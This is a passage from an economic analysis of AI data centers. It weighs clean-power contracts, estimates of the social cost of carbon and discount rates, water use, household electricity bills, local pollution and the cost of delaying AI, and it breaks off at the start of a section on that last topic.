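Between 2024 and early 2026, AI-related companies signed firm contracts for 7.1 gigawatts of conventional nuclear power, mostly from existing plants. Some of these contracts add clean power by paying for restarts, upgrades or longer plant lives, but others may only redirect electricity that the plant would have sold anyway. Conditional agreements for small modular reactors, a new kind of plant that would be partly built in factories, grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in about a year. These reactors would add supply, but few of the agreements have firm financing. The first reactors will not start until around 2030, so a data center that opens in 2027 will need other power for years.

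The IEA projects that yearly electricity generation for data centers will roughly double to more than 1,000 TWh by 2030. It expects renewables and nuclear power to grow quickly but supply only about half of the increase, and gas generation for data centers to more than double, to about 340 TWh.

### Could more clean power mean more AI and no less gas?

Gui and Dai (2026) argue in *Power Couple?* that building more clean power may not cut emissions. In their model, a government decides how much clean power to build for AI, and a developer then decides how capable to make an AI system. More capable systems earn more but need more energy. The developer uses the clean power first, because it is cheaper to run, and buys fossil power for the rest.

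The effect of adding clean power depends on whether the AI system's value grows faster than its energy needs. If energy needs grow faster, the developer is sensitive to electricity costs, and more clean power can both improve the AI and replace fossil fuel. If value grows at least as fast, intermediate systems are less profitable, so the developer builds either a modest system that fits the clean supply or the most capable one possible. Extra clean power can then make the largest system profitable, even though fossil plants would still supply much of its electricity.

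Suppose the most capable system needs 100 TWh a year, smaller systems lose money, clean power costs $50 per megawatt-hour, and gas power costs $90 and emits 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The table shows the emissions if the system earns $8 billion or $12 billion a year before paying for power.

| Clean power available | System earns $8 billion | System earns $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not built, no emissions | 40 million tonnes |
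| 50 TWh | 20 million tonnes | 20 million tonnes |
| 100 TWh | No emissions | No emissions |

With no clean power, the $8 billion system would need $9 billion of gas power, so nobody builds it. Providing 50 TWh of clean power makes it profitable and raises emissions from zero to 20 million tonnes. The $12 billion system is profitable even on gas, so the same clean power halves its emissions. Gui and Dai's warning therefore applies most strongly to AI that is not worth building on fossil power alone. Developers ordering gas turbines today probably think their systems are worth building even on that basis.

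Gui and Dai's own example, based on American data, resembles the $12 billion system. The developer builds the most capable AI regardless, and clean-power contracts meet only 0.6 percent of its demand because additional clean capacity is expensive. In that example, clean capacity would have to cost 77 percent less to supply half the demand.

The 0.6 percent is hard to reconcile with the contracts that companies have signed, even if many of them add little new supply. The model may also count construction costs twice, because it adds the cost of building the plants to the contract price the developer pays for clean power, which normally covers construction. Gui and Dai present their examples as illustrations, and their estimates of how fast AI's value grows rest on three yearly observations for each region. However, they find that value grows faster than energy use in the United States under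 every method they tried.

They add that climate change can strengthen the effect. If AI helps people prepare for floods and storms, a government facing worse weather has more reason to want the best AI, even if it runs partly on gas. They call this the "adaptation trap". As remedies, they suggest cheaper clean power, a higher price for fossil power or a rule that AI companies match their demand with clean supply.

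### The cost per tonne

The cost of cutting emissions by switching to clean power is:

extra cost of clean power per megawatt-hour ÷ tonnes per megawatt-hour of the power it replaces

If clean power costs $50 more per megawatt-hour than gas power, and the gas plant emits 0.40 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, avoiding a tonne costs $125. If clean power replaces coal power at the same $50 premium, avoiding a tonne costs $54, because coal emits 0.93 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The switch is worthwhile if the harm from a tonne of CO2 exceeds the cost of avoiding it.

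At the Colorado site, solar costs $115 per megawatt-hour more than gas when lost computing is ignored, or about $290 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. The cost is high partly because the solar system has to power the data center on its own through the worst weather. Running mostly on solar and burning gas in the cloudiest weeks would avoid most of the emissions at a lower cost per tonne. If lost computing is worth $2.40 per chip-hour and solar is two years faster than gas, the cost per tonne is negative because the developer saves money by choosing solar.

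When clean power is slower to arrive than gas, waiting for it can be expensive. Suppose it costs the same as gas but arrives a year later, and the center would otherwise burn gas for 20 years. For each megawatt-hour of annual use, waiting loses about 1,000 chip-hours, with a rental value of $2,400, and avoids 8 tonnes of emissions over the center's life. If the whole rental value is lost, avoiding a tonne costs $300, before discounting. If only a tenth of it is net surplus, the cost is $30.

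Much of this uncertainty would shrink if developers published when they applied for power, when they received it and when their chips arrived. Newkirk and colleagues had to estimate grid delays from the queues that power plants join, because nobody has systematic records for data centers. The first large off-grid solar centers will show whether two years is realistic. For clean-power contracts, the best evidence would be whether lenders financed the plant before or after the technology company signed. Gui and Dai's warning is harder to check, but it would be evidence for it if a developer canceled a project instead of turning to gas when a clean-power deal fell through.

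## What a tonne of carbon costs the world

The social cost of carbon counts the harm from one more tonne over the whole world and all future years. Whether clean power is worth its extra cost depends on this figure. Published estimates run from about $2 to more than $1,200 a tonne, so the choice of estimate can change the answer for many data centers.

### From one tonne to one number

Researchers estimate the social cost of carbon by running a model of the world economy and climate twice. The first run projects population, income, emissions, and the resulting warming and damage for a century or more. The second run is identical except for a small amount of extra carbon dioxide in one year. The difference in damage between the two runs in each future year, divided by the number of extra tonnes, is the harm one tonne does in that year.

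A tonne warms the planet by roughly half a trillionth of a degree, and most of that warming lasts for centuries. Modelers then estimate the damage from this warming in money. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) averaged three such estimates, one of which adds up the costs of deaths from heat and cold, lost harvests, energy bills and coastal flooding in each country. The agency thought its figure was probably too low because it left out most damage from extreme weather and the risk of crossing a critical climate threshold.

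The last step is to discount the harm. Suppose one tonne does $1 of harm next year, and the harm grows by 1 percent a year and stops after 200 years. The total is about $630, but its value today is far lower.

| When the harm happens | Value today at 3% | Value today at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 50 | $31 | $39 |
| Years 51 to 100 | $12 | $24 |
| Years 101 to 200 | $6 | $23 |
| Total | $49 | $86 |

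Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point raises the cost of a tonne of carbon by three quarters, and about four fifths of the increase comes from harm more than 50 years in the future.

### Why the estimates differ

In 2021 the US government valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $51, using a central discount rate of 3 percent. Two years later the EPA chose a rate of 2 percent and raised the value to $190, an increase of about 273 percent according to Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024). The lower rate probably explains only part of the increase, since the EPA's method gives $120 even at 2.5 percent. The rest comes from newer research on the climate and the damage it causes. A tonne emitted later does more harm because the world will be hotter and richer, so *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse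 gases* lists $210 for 2025 and $230 for 2030.

DICE, built by the economist William Nordhaus, is the best known of the older models. Its 2016 version puts the cost at $43 a tonne. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) trace most of the gap between DICE and higher estimates to DICE's discount rate, its simple picture of the climate and its assumption that warming doesn't slow economic growth.

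Moore and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The mean was $132 per tonne but the median was only $39, because a few estimates were very high. They then surveyed the researchers behind those studies, and the 48 who answered in full put the true cost at $142 on average, more than double what they thought the literature showed. They also trained a statistical model on the published estimates and used it to predict what the studies would have found with the methods and discount rates that experts prefer. The result has a median of $185 and a mean of $283.

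The mean is the better guide for a government weighing costs against benefits, because it accounts for the small chance of very severe damage. But the method can only reweight existing studies, so it repeats any error they share. Most of the 176 researchers invited didn't complete the survey, and those who did may have been the most worried.

Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate the cost at more than $1,200 a tonne. Earlier studies measured how a country's output changed when that country was unusually hot, and found that a permanent rise of 1°C cuts output by 1 to 3 percent. Bilal and Känzig measured how output changed when the whole world was unusually hot, and found that the same rise cuts it by more than 20 percent. They argue that droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on the temperature of the world's oceans, so studies of local heat miss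 much of the damage. When they used local temperatures in their own model, the estimate fell to $149 a tonne.

Their evidence has weaknesses. Each year has only one global temperature, so their main sample has just 60 temperature observations, even though it covers 173 countries. They also have to infer the effect of a large, permanent rise in temperature from small, temporary swings. They checked that recessions, commodity prices and El Niño didn't explain the result, and a record going back to 1860 gave a similar one. If they are right, the world would be more than 20 percent richer today had it not warmed since 1960, and it would be surprising for economists to have overlooked a loss that large.

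Owen and Schneider (2026), in *The Global Versus Local Identification of Macroeconomic Damages*, object that a single global figure does not show where or how the losses occur. They also note that *Nature* retracted another very high estimate, partly because an error in the data for Uzbekistan had affected the global result. They would still keep Bilal and Känzig's finding within the range of possibilities. Someone who gave it even a one in ten chance, and otherwise accepted the EPA's estimate, should value a tonne at about $290.

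At the other extreme, Agarwala and Tol (2026), in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon*, use $7 per tonne of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their figure is about $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They say it is low mainly because they assume that people become less vulnerable to the climate as they get richer. That is plausible for farmers who move to office jobs or families who buy air conditioning, but less so for cities that flood.

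The newest estimate is $179, down from $204, from a team that Frances Moore also led. The team added the cost of work lost to heat, which raised the estimate by $41, but cut its estimate of farm losses from $95 to $29 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon*).

The table applies these figures to the 50-megawatt data center that emits 160,000 tonnes a year. The estimates use slightly different years and price levels.

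| Estimate | Dollars per tonne | Yearly harm from the center |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwala and Tol | 2 | $0.3 million |
| DICE, 2016 version | 43 | $7 million |
| US government, 2021 | 51 | $8 million |
| Frances Moore's team, 2026 | 179 | $29 million |
| EPA, 2023 | 190 | $30 million |
| Moore and colleagues, mean | 283 | $45 million |
| Bilal and Känzig | over 1,200 | over $190 million |

### What American agencies use now

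The official American figure was $42 a tonne under Barack Obama, less than $5 in Donald Trump's first term and $190 under Joe Biden, according to the journalist Lisa Friedman. Federal agencies now have no common figure. In a White House memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) told them to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, to count only harm within the United States, and not to put a dollar value on emissions even when they have to measure them. Clark's reason was that the uncertainties are too great.

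The estimates above are uncertain, but none of them is zero, and leaving the harm out of a calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA expected the repeal to add 8,300 million tonnes of emissions by 2055. It estimated a net effect between a loss of $180 billion and a gain of $920 billion, without pricing any climate damage. At a social cost of carbon of roughly $110 a tonne, the damage from those emissions would cancel out even the $920 billion gain.

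Estimates of the harm to the United States alone from a tonne emitted in 2030 run from $10 to $64, compared with the EPA's worldwide estimate of $230. If every country counted only the harm to itself, each would emit too much and all would be worse off.

California, Minnesota and New York still use official values for the social cost of carbon, and the energy plan that Virginia's governor released this fall mentions it (Pope, 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*). Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so the value it chooses could matter more than most.

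### The Ramsey rule, and what AI does to it

Economists usually derive the discount rate from a formula that the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey developed in 1928:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The last term, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which people's well-being counts for less simply because they live later.

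Ramsey thought any ρ above zero was "ethically indefensible", because suffering in 2150 is as real as suffering today. Many philosophers agree, though some accept a small ρ to allow for the chance that humanity will have died out. Other economists prefer to base the discount rate on returns in financial markets. If an investment earns 3 percent a year, they argue, spending money on a climate policy that returns less leaves future people worse off than investing the money for them. This argument holds only if someone makes the investment and passes it on to them.

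With ρ at 0.5 percent, η at 1.5 and growth at 1 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent. If AI raised growth to 2 percent, the rate would be 3.5 percent, and if it raised growth to 5 percent, the rate would be 8 percent. A harm of $1,000 a century from now is worth $138 today at a 2 percent rate and 45 cents at 8 percent. On this reasoning, people in 2126 will be so rich that losing $1,000 will matter little to them.

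But richer people also have more to lose. If warming destroys a fixed share of income, the damage grows as fast as the economy. The next table shows the cost of a tonne that does $1 of harm next year and keeps doing harm forever.

| Growth in income per person | Discount rate | Cost if the harm stays at $1 a year | Cost if the harm grows with income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | $50 | $100 |
| 2% | 3.5% | $29 | $67 |
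| 5% | 8% | $13 | $33 |

When harm grows in proportion to income, doubling growth lowers the cost of a tonne by a third, much less than the higher discount rate alone would. If η is 1, the greater harm offsets the higher discount rate and growth doesn't change the cost, while for η below 1 faster growth raises it.

So an AI boom would probably reduce the social cost of carbon, but there are three reasons not to count on a large reduction. The first is that nobody knows whether the boom will come. With an even chance of 1 percent or 5 percent growth, the average cost in the last column is $67, compared with $50 if growth were certain to be 3 percent. The average is higher because the cost is greater when growth is slow and people are least able to bear the damage.

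Money also can't replace everything that warming destroys. If AI made manufactured goods abundant while coral reefs disappeared, people would value the remaining reefs more highly. Moore and colleagues find that models accounting for this effect give carbon cost estimates about 50 percent higher.

The formula also uses average income. If AI's gains go mostly to people in rich countries, a farmer in Bangladesh may be little better off in 2080 than today, and there is no reason to count that farmer's losses for less.

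### Harms too small to notice

At $190 a tonne, the 50-megawatt center does about $30 million of harm a year. Spread evenly over eight billion people, that is less than half a cent each. Nobody would notice losing that little, so it can seem reasonable to ignore the harm.

The philosopher Derek Parfit attacked this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer presses a button a thousand times, and each press increases the victim's pain by too little to feel, until the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button only once, which adds one tiny increment to the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what a set of such acts does together,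 even if no victim can feel the effect of any one of them.

The harms from data centers add up in the same way. About 2,200 centers like this one would emit the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for 2035, and the harm would come to more than $8 a person each year. Anyone who ignores tiny harms ought to ignore tiny benefits too, and much of AI's value consists of a few minutes saved by very many people.

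Half a cent each is only an average, because warming kills some people, ruins others and leaves many almost untouched. The philosopher John Broome argues that an emitter should therefore consider expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. In *Climate Matters* (2012), he estimated that a typical person in a rich country emits about 800 tonnes over a lifetime, and that those emissions destroy more than six months of healthy life. At that rate, the 50-megawatt center destroys about a hundred years of healthy life for every year it runs.

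### Whose dollars count

Most estimates treat a dollar lost in Ghana like a dollar lost in Germany. On that basis, Agarwala and Tol calculate how much each country would owe the others for the harm done by its current emissions. Japan, France and Germany would receive the largest payments, because damage in rich countries costs more dollars and these three emit little for the size of their economies.

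The alternative is to weight losses by income. If η is 1, a person's weight is average income divided by that person's income. Suppose a tonne does $50 of harm to people who earn $40,000 a year and $50 to people who earn $2,500, and average income is $10,000. The rich group's weight is a quarter and the poor group's is four, so the weighted harm is $12.50 + $200 = $212.50, instead of $100. Moore and colleagues find that such weights more than double the published estimates on average, the largest effect of any change they examined. Germany's environment agency uses them and gets $223 a tonne, or $777 if it also sets ρ to zero.

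Anyone who weights the harm also has to weight the benefits. If the center's surplus goes to people who earn $40,000, each dollar of it counts for only 25 cents. A surplus of $100 per tonne emitted would equal the unweighted harm, but with weights it is worth $25 against a harm of $212.50. Weights therefore matter more in this comparison than in the social cost of carbon, unless the people who gain from AI are as poor as those who lose from warming.

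The experts Moore and colleagues surveyed were more divided over income weights than over any other change, and 19 percent thought the weights made estimates worse. One objection to the weights is that governments can help the poor more cheaply by sending them money than by blocking a profitable project. That objection would be strong if data center owners or their governments did send the money.

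Rejecting equity weights is harder for anyone who accepts the Ramsey rule, because both rest on η. The rule discounts the losses of future people because they will be richer. By the same logic, the losses of poor people today should count for more. American estimates have generally applied this reasoning across time, which lowers the cost of carbon, but not across countries, which would raise it.

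### Deaths per tonne, and the objection from rights

Some researchers measure the harm in deaths instead of dollars. In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon* (2021), Daniel Bressler estimated that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 will cause one extra death from heat by 2100. At that rate, a year of emissions from the 50-megawatt center would kill about 36 people. Bressler assumed that emissions would stay high and the world would warm by about 4°C. If governments cut emissions sharply, each tonne would cause roughly half as many deaths. Even then, the estimate implies considerably more harm than Broome's.

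By 2100 warming may cause 140 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people in Accra, Ghana, while milder winters prevent about 150 per 100,000 in Berlin, according to a study summarized by the investment firm Mirova. The study values the deaths caused by one tonne of emissions at about $37. Such figures depend on what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Poorer people would pay less, so economists usually assign a lower value to a death in Accra than to one in Berlin.

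Many people object to adding up costs and benefits at all, because it treats the victims as if they had agreed to the trade. They hold that nobody may kill a person in Accra to make other people richer, however much richer.

Someone in Accra may gain little from an American data center and has no say in whether it opens. This weakens the usual reply that every society accepts some deaths in exchange for ordinary conveniences, such as roads. Governments build roads knowing that people will die on them, and hardly anyone thinks this violates the victims' rights. But the people at risk on a road are mostly the people who use it, and they can vote on the speed limit.

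Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. If AI speeds up a treatment for malaria, more people in Accra could die if the data center is stopped than if it runs. Someone who cares about rights may answer that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, even if building the data center would save more lives. People have long argued about that distinction, and facts about carbon don't settle it. But a strict ban on emissions that might kill someone would rule out heating hospitals with gas, which few people would accept.

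The objection is a stronger argument for cleaning up data centers than for stopping them. Broome thinks people owe it to those they harm to cause no net emissions, and that they can do this by paying for an equal cut in emissions elsewhere. If a data center's owner pays for clean power, or for a cut that would not otherwise have happened, the center adds nothing to the risk in Accra, and no one has to weigh deaths against income. A carbon tax does less, because a company can pay it and keep emitting.

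### What evidence can settle

The largest factual dispute is over how much warming harms the economy, and time will help to resolve it. The world is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree a decade. By Bilal and Känzig's estimate, each decade of warming should eventually reduce world output by about 5 percent, while older estimates put the loss at less than 1 percent. A difference that large should become visible, although an economic boom caused by AI would make it harder to see.

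Researchers can also add effects that the models leave out. Few models yet include drought, tropical storms or wildfires, according to 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *Climate change related labour productivity and income loss*. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, find that allowing for seasons that warm at different speeds adds about 16 percent to the projected loss of growth. The $41 estimate for work lost to heat has a 90 percent confidence interval of $1 to $108, which better records of working hours could narrow.

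No measurement can show whether a death in 2150 matters as much as one today, whether an American government should care about harm in Ghana, or whether a gain in income can make up for a death. Moore and colleagues find that discounting explains about a quarter of the variation among published estimates, more than any other factor, and the discount rate is partly a moral choice. Evidence about growth and interest rates can inform g and, on some views, ρ and η, but it can't show that people ought to discount the future at market rates.

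## Water, power bills and local air

A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever a power plant releases it, but a data center's other harms fall mainly on people who live near it or share its grid. Water shortages, noise and exhaust can be external damage, which counts in favor of a slowdown. Higher power bills are harder to classify, because much of the extra money households pay is a transfer to power plant owners.

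### Water

Many data centers evaporate water on site for cooling, and the coal and gas plants that power them evaporate more. The water rates in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid give these totals for the 50-megawatt center, in millions of liters a year.

| Cooling system | At the site | Total with wind power | Total with gas power | Total with coal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chillers | 13 | 18 | 530 | 980 |
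| Water-cooled chillers | 830 | 840 | 1,340 | 1,800 |

The 830 million liters are about what 7,000 Americans use at home. Air-cooled chillers use almost none of that water, but they need more electricity. A town that requires them therefore saves water but increases carbon emissions if the extra power comes from coal or gas. The power plant's share of the water may also come from a different river, far from the town.

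The largest water figure in the public debate comes from a June 2026 report by the United Nations University. According to UNRIC's *UN Scientists*, data centers' water footprint will equal the basic household needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa by 2030. Borenstein (2026), in *Energy, Water Use and Pollution of AI and Data Centers*, notes that the report covers energy use and doesn't examine the water that cools the centers.

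Even without cooling, the figure is surprisingly high. If basic needs are 20 liters per person per day, the footprint is 9.5 trillion liters. The report projects that data centers will use 935 TWh in 2030, which would mean about 10 liters per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.2 for gas and 2.2 for coal in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. The UN researchers probably count water very broadly, perhaps including evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. The footprint also covers all data centers, and AI used only about a fifth of their electricity last year, according to Reuters' *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* (2026).

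A global total can't show whether a particular town will run short of water. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's research agency, JLARC, found that most of the state's data centers use no more water than a large office building, but a few use far more. Virginia has plenty of water overall, yet some localities have little surface water and depend on limited groundwater. The state regulates how much water utilities withdraw but pays less attention to how a locality divides it. This matters because data centers often compete with households for drinking water, which made up 78 percent of the water that Google reported in 2024.

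At $2 per thousand liters, a rough price for city water, the water-cooled center would pay about $1.7 million a year for water. Its climate damage is about $30 million at $190 a tonne. If the water price reflects how scarce the water is, the owner already bears the cost and there is no external damage to add. In a dry basin where the price is far too low, the damage from water use could be ten times the water bill, and the best remedy would be to raise the price or require air cooling.

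### When new demand raises power bills

Utilities have large fixed costs for plants and lines, which they recover from all their customers. Suppose a utility spends $1.4 billion a year to sell 10 million megawatt-hours, an average of $140 each, and data centers then buy 2 million more. If the extra power costs $100 per megawatt-hour to supply, the average falls to $133. If the utility has to build new plants and the extra power costs $180, the average rises to $147.

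New demand from data centers seems to have lowered power prices for most of the past decade. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that doubling a state's data center capacity cut household prices by about 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. To isolate the effect of data centers, the team used each state's mileage in the 1947 interstate highway plan, since fiber cables follow highways and data centers follow cables. The method fails if highways affect power prices in some other way, and simpler comparisons within regions found almost no effect. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the estimated fall was half as large.

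The consultancy E3 reached a similar result for Dominion, Virginia's largest utility. In *The Load Factor Effect*, Ahern, Alberg and colleagues (2026) calculate that growth in data centers cost the utility $704 million in 2023, while the centers' share of the bill grew by $763 million. A typical household saved about $2 a month. The developer CloudHQ paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The calculation includes the cost of new plants and power lines but not any effect of data centers on regional power prices, which have since risen sharply.

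Those prices are the main reason to doubt that past trends will continue. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. When expected demand rises, the auction price can rise for every plant, including old ones. Data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the charges from four auctions, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. The firm estimates that this raised the cost of wholesale power by $11 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026.

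In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 data-center projects they had announced for 2030. Household power would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, with two thirds of the increase coming from wholesale prices. If developers built only a quarter of the projects, the wholesale increase would still be about 60 percent as large.

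JLARC found that Virginia's data centers were paying their full share of costs in 2024, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. That household paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. The $37 estimate assumes that utilities meet all the expected demand while following the state's clean energy law, which JLARC considers very difficult. The $14 estimate assumes that they meet half the demand.

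| Estimate | Place and time | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ahern and colleagues | Dominion, 2023 | −$2 |
| Monitoring Analytics | PJM, early 2026, if utilities pass on the whole charge | +$11 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas, summer 2030 | +$16 |
| JLARC | Dominion, 2040 | +$14 to +$37 |

These figures are for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Actual bills have risen much less so far. Rutgers (2026) compared ZIP codes with and without data centers and found increases of $0.90 to $1.84 a month, too small to distinguish from chance. But utilities often take years to recover new costs through household rates, so bills may not yet reflect the recent auctions. Savings can also fail to reach customers. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining old sales figures with new costs when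 they set rates, which keeps prices high even when sales have grown.

### A transfer and a real cost

Suppose customers buy 100 million megawatt-hours a year at $50 each, and new data centers push the price to $60. If the existing customers use as much as before, they pay $1 billion more a year. The owners of existing plants receive that $1 billion for producing the same electricity, so it is a transfer from customers to plant owners. The data centers pay $60 for their own power, which covers the cost of producing it. The existing customers are worse off, but the world as a whole has not lost $1 billion, so it would be a mistake to add that amount to the external damage.

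Some effects in power markets do use up resources. If a utility builds a gas plant for data centers that never open, the steel and labor are wasted. That risk is substantial in PJM. Utility Dive reports that the market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers, including $6.2 billion to data centers not yet built. A household that stops cooling its home because power is too expensive also loses more than money.

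High prices should eventually attract new plants and end the extra payments customers make to existing ones. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, but obstacles outside the market keep companies from building supply fast enough, according to Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*. Those obstacles prolong the extra payments.

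### Generators, noise and land

Nearly all data centers keep diesel generators for power failures. Without pollution controls, they emit about 45 times as much nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity as gas power, by the rates in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. But the generators run very little. If the 50-megawatt center ran on diesel for 50 hours a year, it would emit about 38 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, compared with about 150 tonnes from running on gas all year. JLARC found that data centers' diesel generators produced less than 4 percent of Northern Virginia's nitrogen oxides. Their share could still be large close to the data centers, which the state was studying when JLARC published its report.

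Turbines that run around the clock are a bigger concern. Elon Musk's data center in Memphis ran on gas turbines before it was connected to the grid, and the county treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit. In April 2025 environmental lawyers photographed 35 of them, and in July the county issued a permit for 15. How much they harmed residents' health is still in dispute. The county could have prevented this without a halt to all data centers by requiring a permit and pollution controls before the first turbine started.

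Noise causes fewer problems but can be miserable for the people it affects. According to JLARC, most data centers draw no noise complaints, but some near homes produce a constant low hum. Measurements in nearby neighborhoods range from 40 to 59 decibels, and the World Health Organization recommends keeping road traffic noise below 45 decibels at night. The hum seldom violates local noise ordinances, which Virginia's towns wrote to deal with noise such as parties and barking dogs.

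Data centers also take up land, and their power supply can take up much more. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, covers about 1,200 acres of former farmland. An Apple-backed solar farm in Texas uses 2,300 acres to produce at most 300 megawatts, so switching to clean power can reduce pollution while using more countryside. Neighbors who lose a view or a quiet road usually get no compensation, unlike the landowners who sell.

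### Who gains and who pays

The gains and costs of data centers often go to different places. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. A typical center employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens. Virginia gave up $928 million in sales tax on data center equipment in the 2023 fiscal year. A household in Ohio can pay higher auction charges because of centers in Virginia and receive none of the tax revenue. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* describes a study in which lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

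Economists often judge such a project by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A project passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose a data center has a net surplus of $200 million a year and raises the bills of a million households by $60 each. Power plant owners receive that $60 million and could return it without being worse off than before. The center would still have its $200 million surplus, so the project easily passes.

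But the test doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. The economist Amartya Sen objected that it is redundant if they do and unconvincing if they don't. Someone who breaks a neighbor's window still owes them a new one, and showing that they could afford to pay for it isn't enough. Defenders answer that if a society approves every project with a net gain, nearly everyone will end up better off, because people who lose from one project gain from others. That is less persuasive when the same rural households keep losing.

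The households' complaint is a stronger reason to compensate them than to stop the data center. A halt would save them $60 million but cost everyone else $260 million, including the plant owners' loss. It would be worthwhile only if a dollar to these households counted more than four times as much as a dollar to others. Sending each household $60 would cost far less than a halt, so a government should prefer a halt only if it can't get those who gain from the center to pay.

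### Rates, payments and siting rules

Utilities can put data centers in a separate rate class and make them commit to paying even if they use less power than planned. AEP Ohio, for example, proposed that for at least 12 years, large centers pay for at least 85 percent of the energy they expect to need. Dominion has a new rate with long contracts, exit fees and collateral. Ahern and colleagues think it would recover most of the cost of unused plants if the data centers left, but other customers would have to cover the rest.

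*It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* (Kury, 2026) explains why it is difficult to decide what a data center owes. A center 50 yards from a substation should clearly pay for the wire between them. But if the substation also needs an upgrade, everyone on the grid will use it, and the company's hired experts will argue that the company owes only a small share. Consumer advocates in many states can't side with households because they must represent all customers equally. Regulators also divide some costs by how much power each group uses at the hour of highest demand, and a data center may be able to lower its share by cutting its use for just that hour.

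Separate rates also can't protect households from higher wholesale prices. A pause in Virginia wouldn't either, since JLARC warns that data centers might move to other PJM states and raise prices across the region. Monitoring Analytics proposes buying capacity for data centers in a separate auction. Only new power plants could bid, so data centers would pay for their own supply and existing plants would gain nothing from the data centers' arrival. This would address the transfer better than a pause, but it would come too late to change the charges already set at auction through May 2029.

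Zhou and colleagues find that building gas plants beside Texas data centers would cut the increase in household power costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents, mostly by lowering wholesale prices. But the plants would also bring exhaust closer to the centers' neighbors and commit the owners to gas, so a state that allowed them would need strict air permits and a carbon price.

Siting rules are simpler. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, partly because some localities didn't classify them as industrial. JLARC recommends putting noise limits in zoning rules, which can carry heavier penalties than the $500 maximum under noise ordinances. Localities can also require data centers to be set back from houses, or to use air cooling where water is short, and can spend some of the new tax revenue on the nearest residents.

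With rules like these in force, noise, water and diesel exhaust give little support to a general slowdown, because they depend so much on the site. Power supply is a stronger reason to slow down in regions that can't build plants and lines in time, because new centers there will raise prices or make blackouts more likely, whatever their neighbors receive. Watten and colleagues find that data centers have lowered bills, but they say that delaying connections while shortages last, or charging data centers the full extra cost, could avoid a price rise. A region could also let a center open early if the center agreed to shut down when power ran short.

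Better records would narrow the disagreement. Towns need to know how much water each data center uses in the driest month, since a yearly total can hide a summer shortage. Air monitoring beside on-site turbines, before and after they start running, would settle much of the argument over cases like Memphis. Researchers could track the same households' power bills for several years, long enough for utilities to pass on their new costs. In its auction for the year beginning in June 2027, PJM assumed about 13,000 megawatts of data centers beyond those already in its load figures. By the summer of 2028, meter readings will show how many of those megawatts arrived, and how much customers paid for the ones that didn't.

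## What is lost when AI arrives later

A state deciding whether to pause data centers can measure their water use and their effect on power bills, but it can't measure the services people would have had if AI had come sooner. Economists have to estimate that forgone benefit, and their estimates depend on how much of AI a slowdown actually holds back.

### The cost of a year

Suppose AI will produce benefits for many years, and a slowdown moves the whole stream back by d years. At a discount rate of r, the share of its present value that the world loses is:

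1 − e^(−r × d)

At a discount rate of 3 percent, delaying AI by one year loses about 3 percent of the total present value of its benefits, and a five-year delay loses about 14 percent. At that rate, a benefit that stays the same forever is worth about 33 times its yearly amount, so a one-year delay loses almost exactly one year's benefit.

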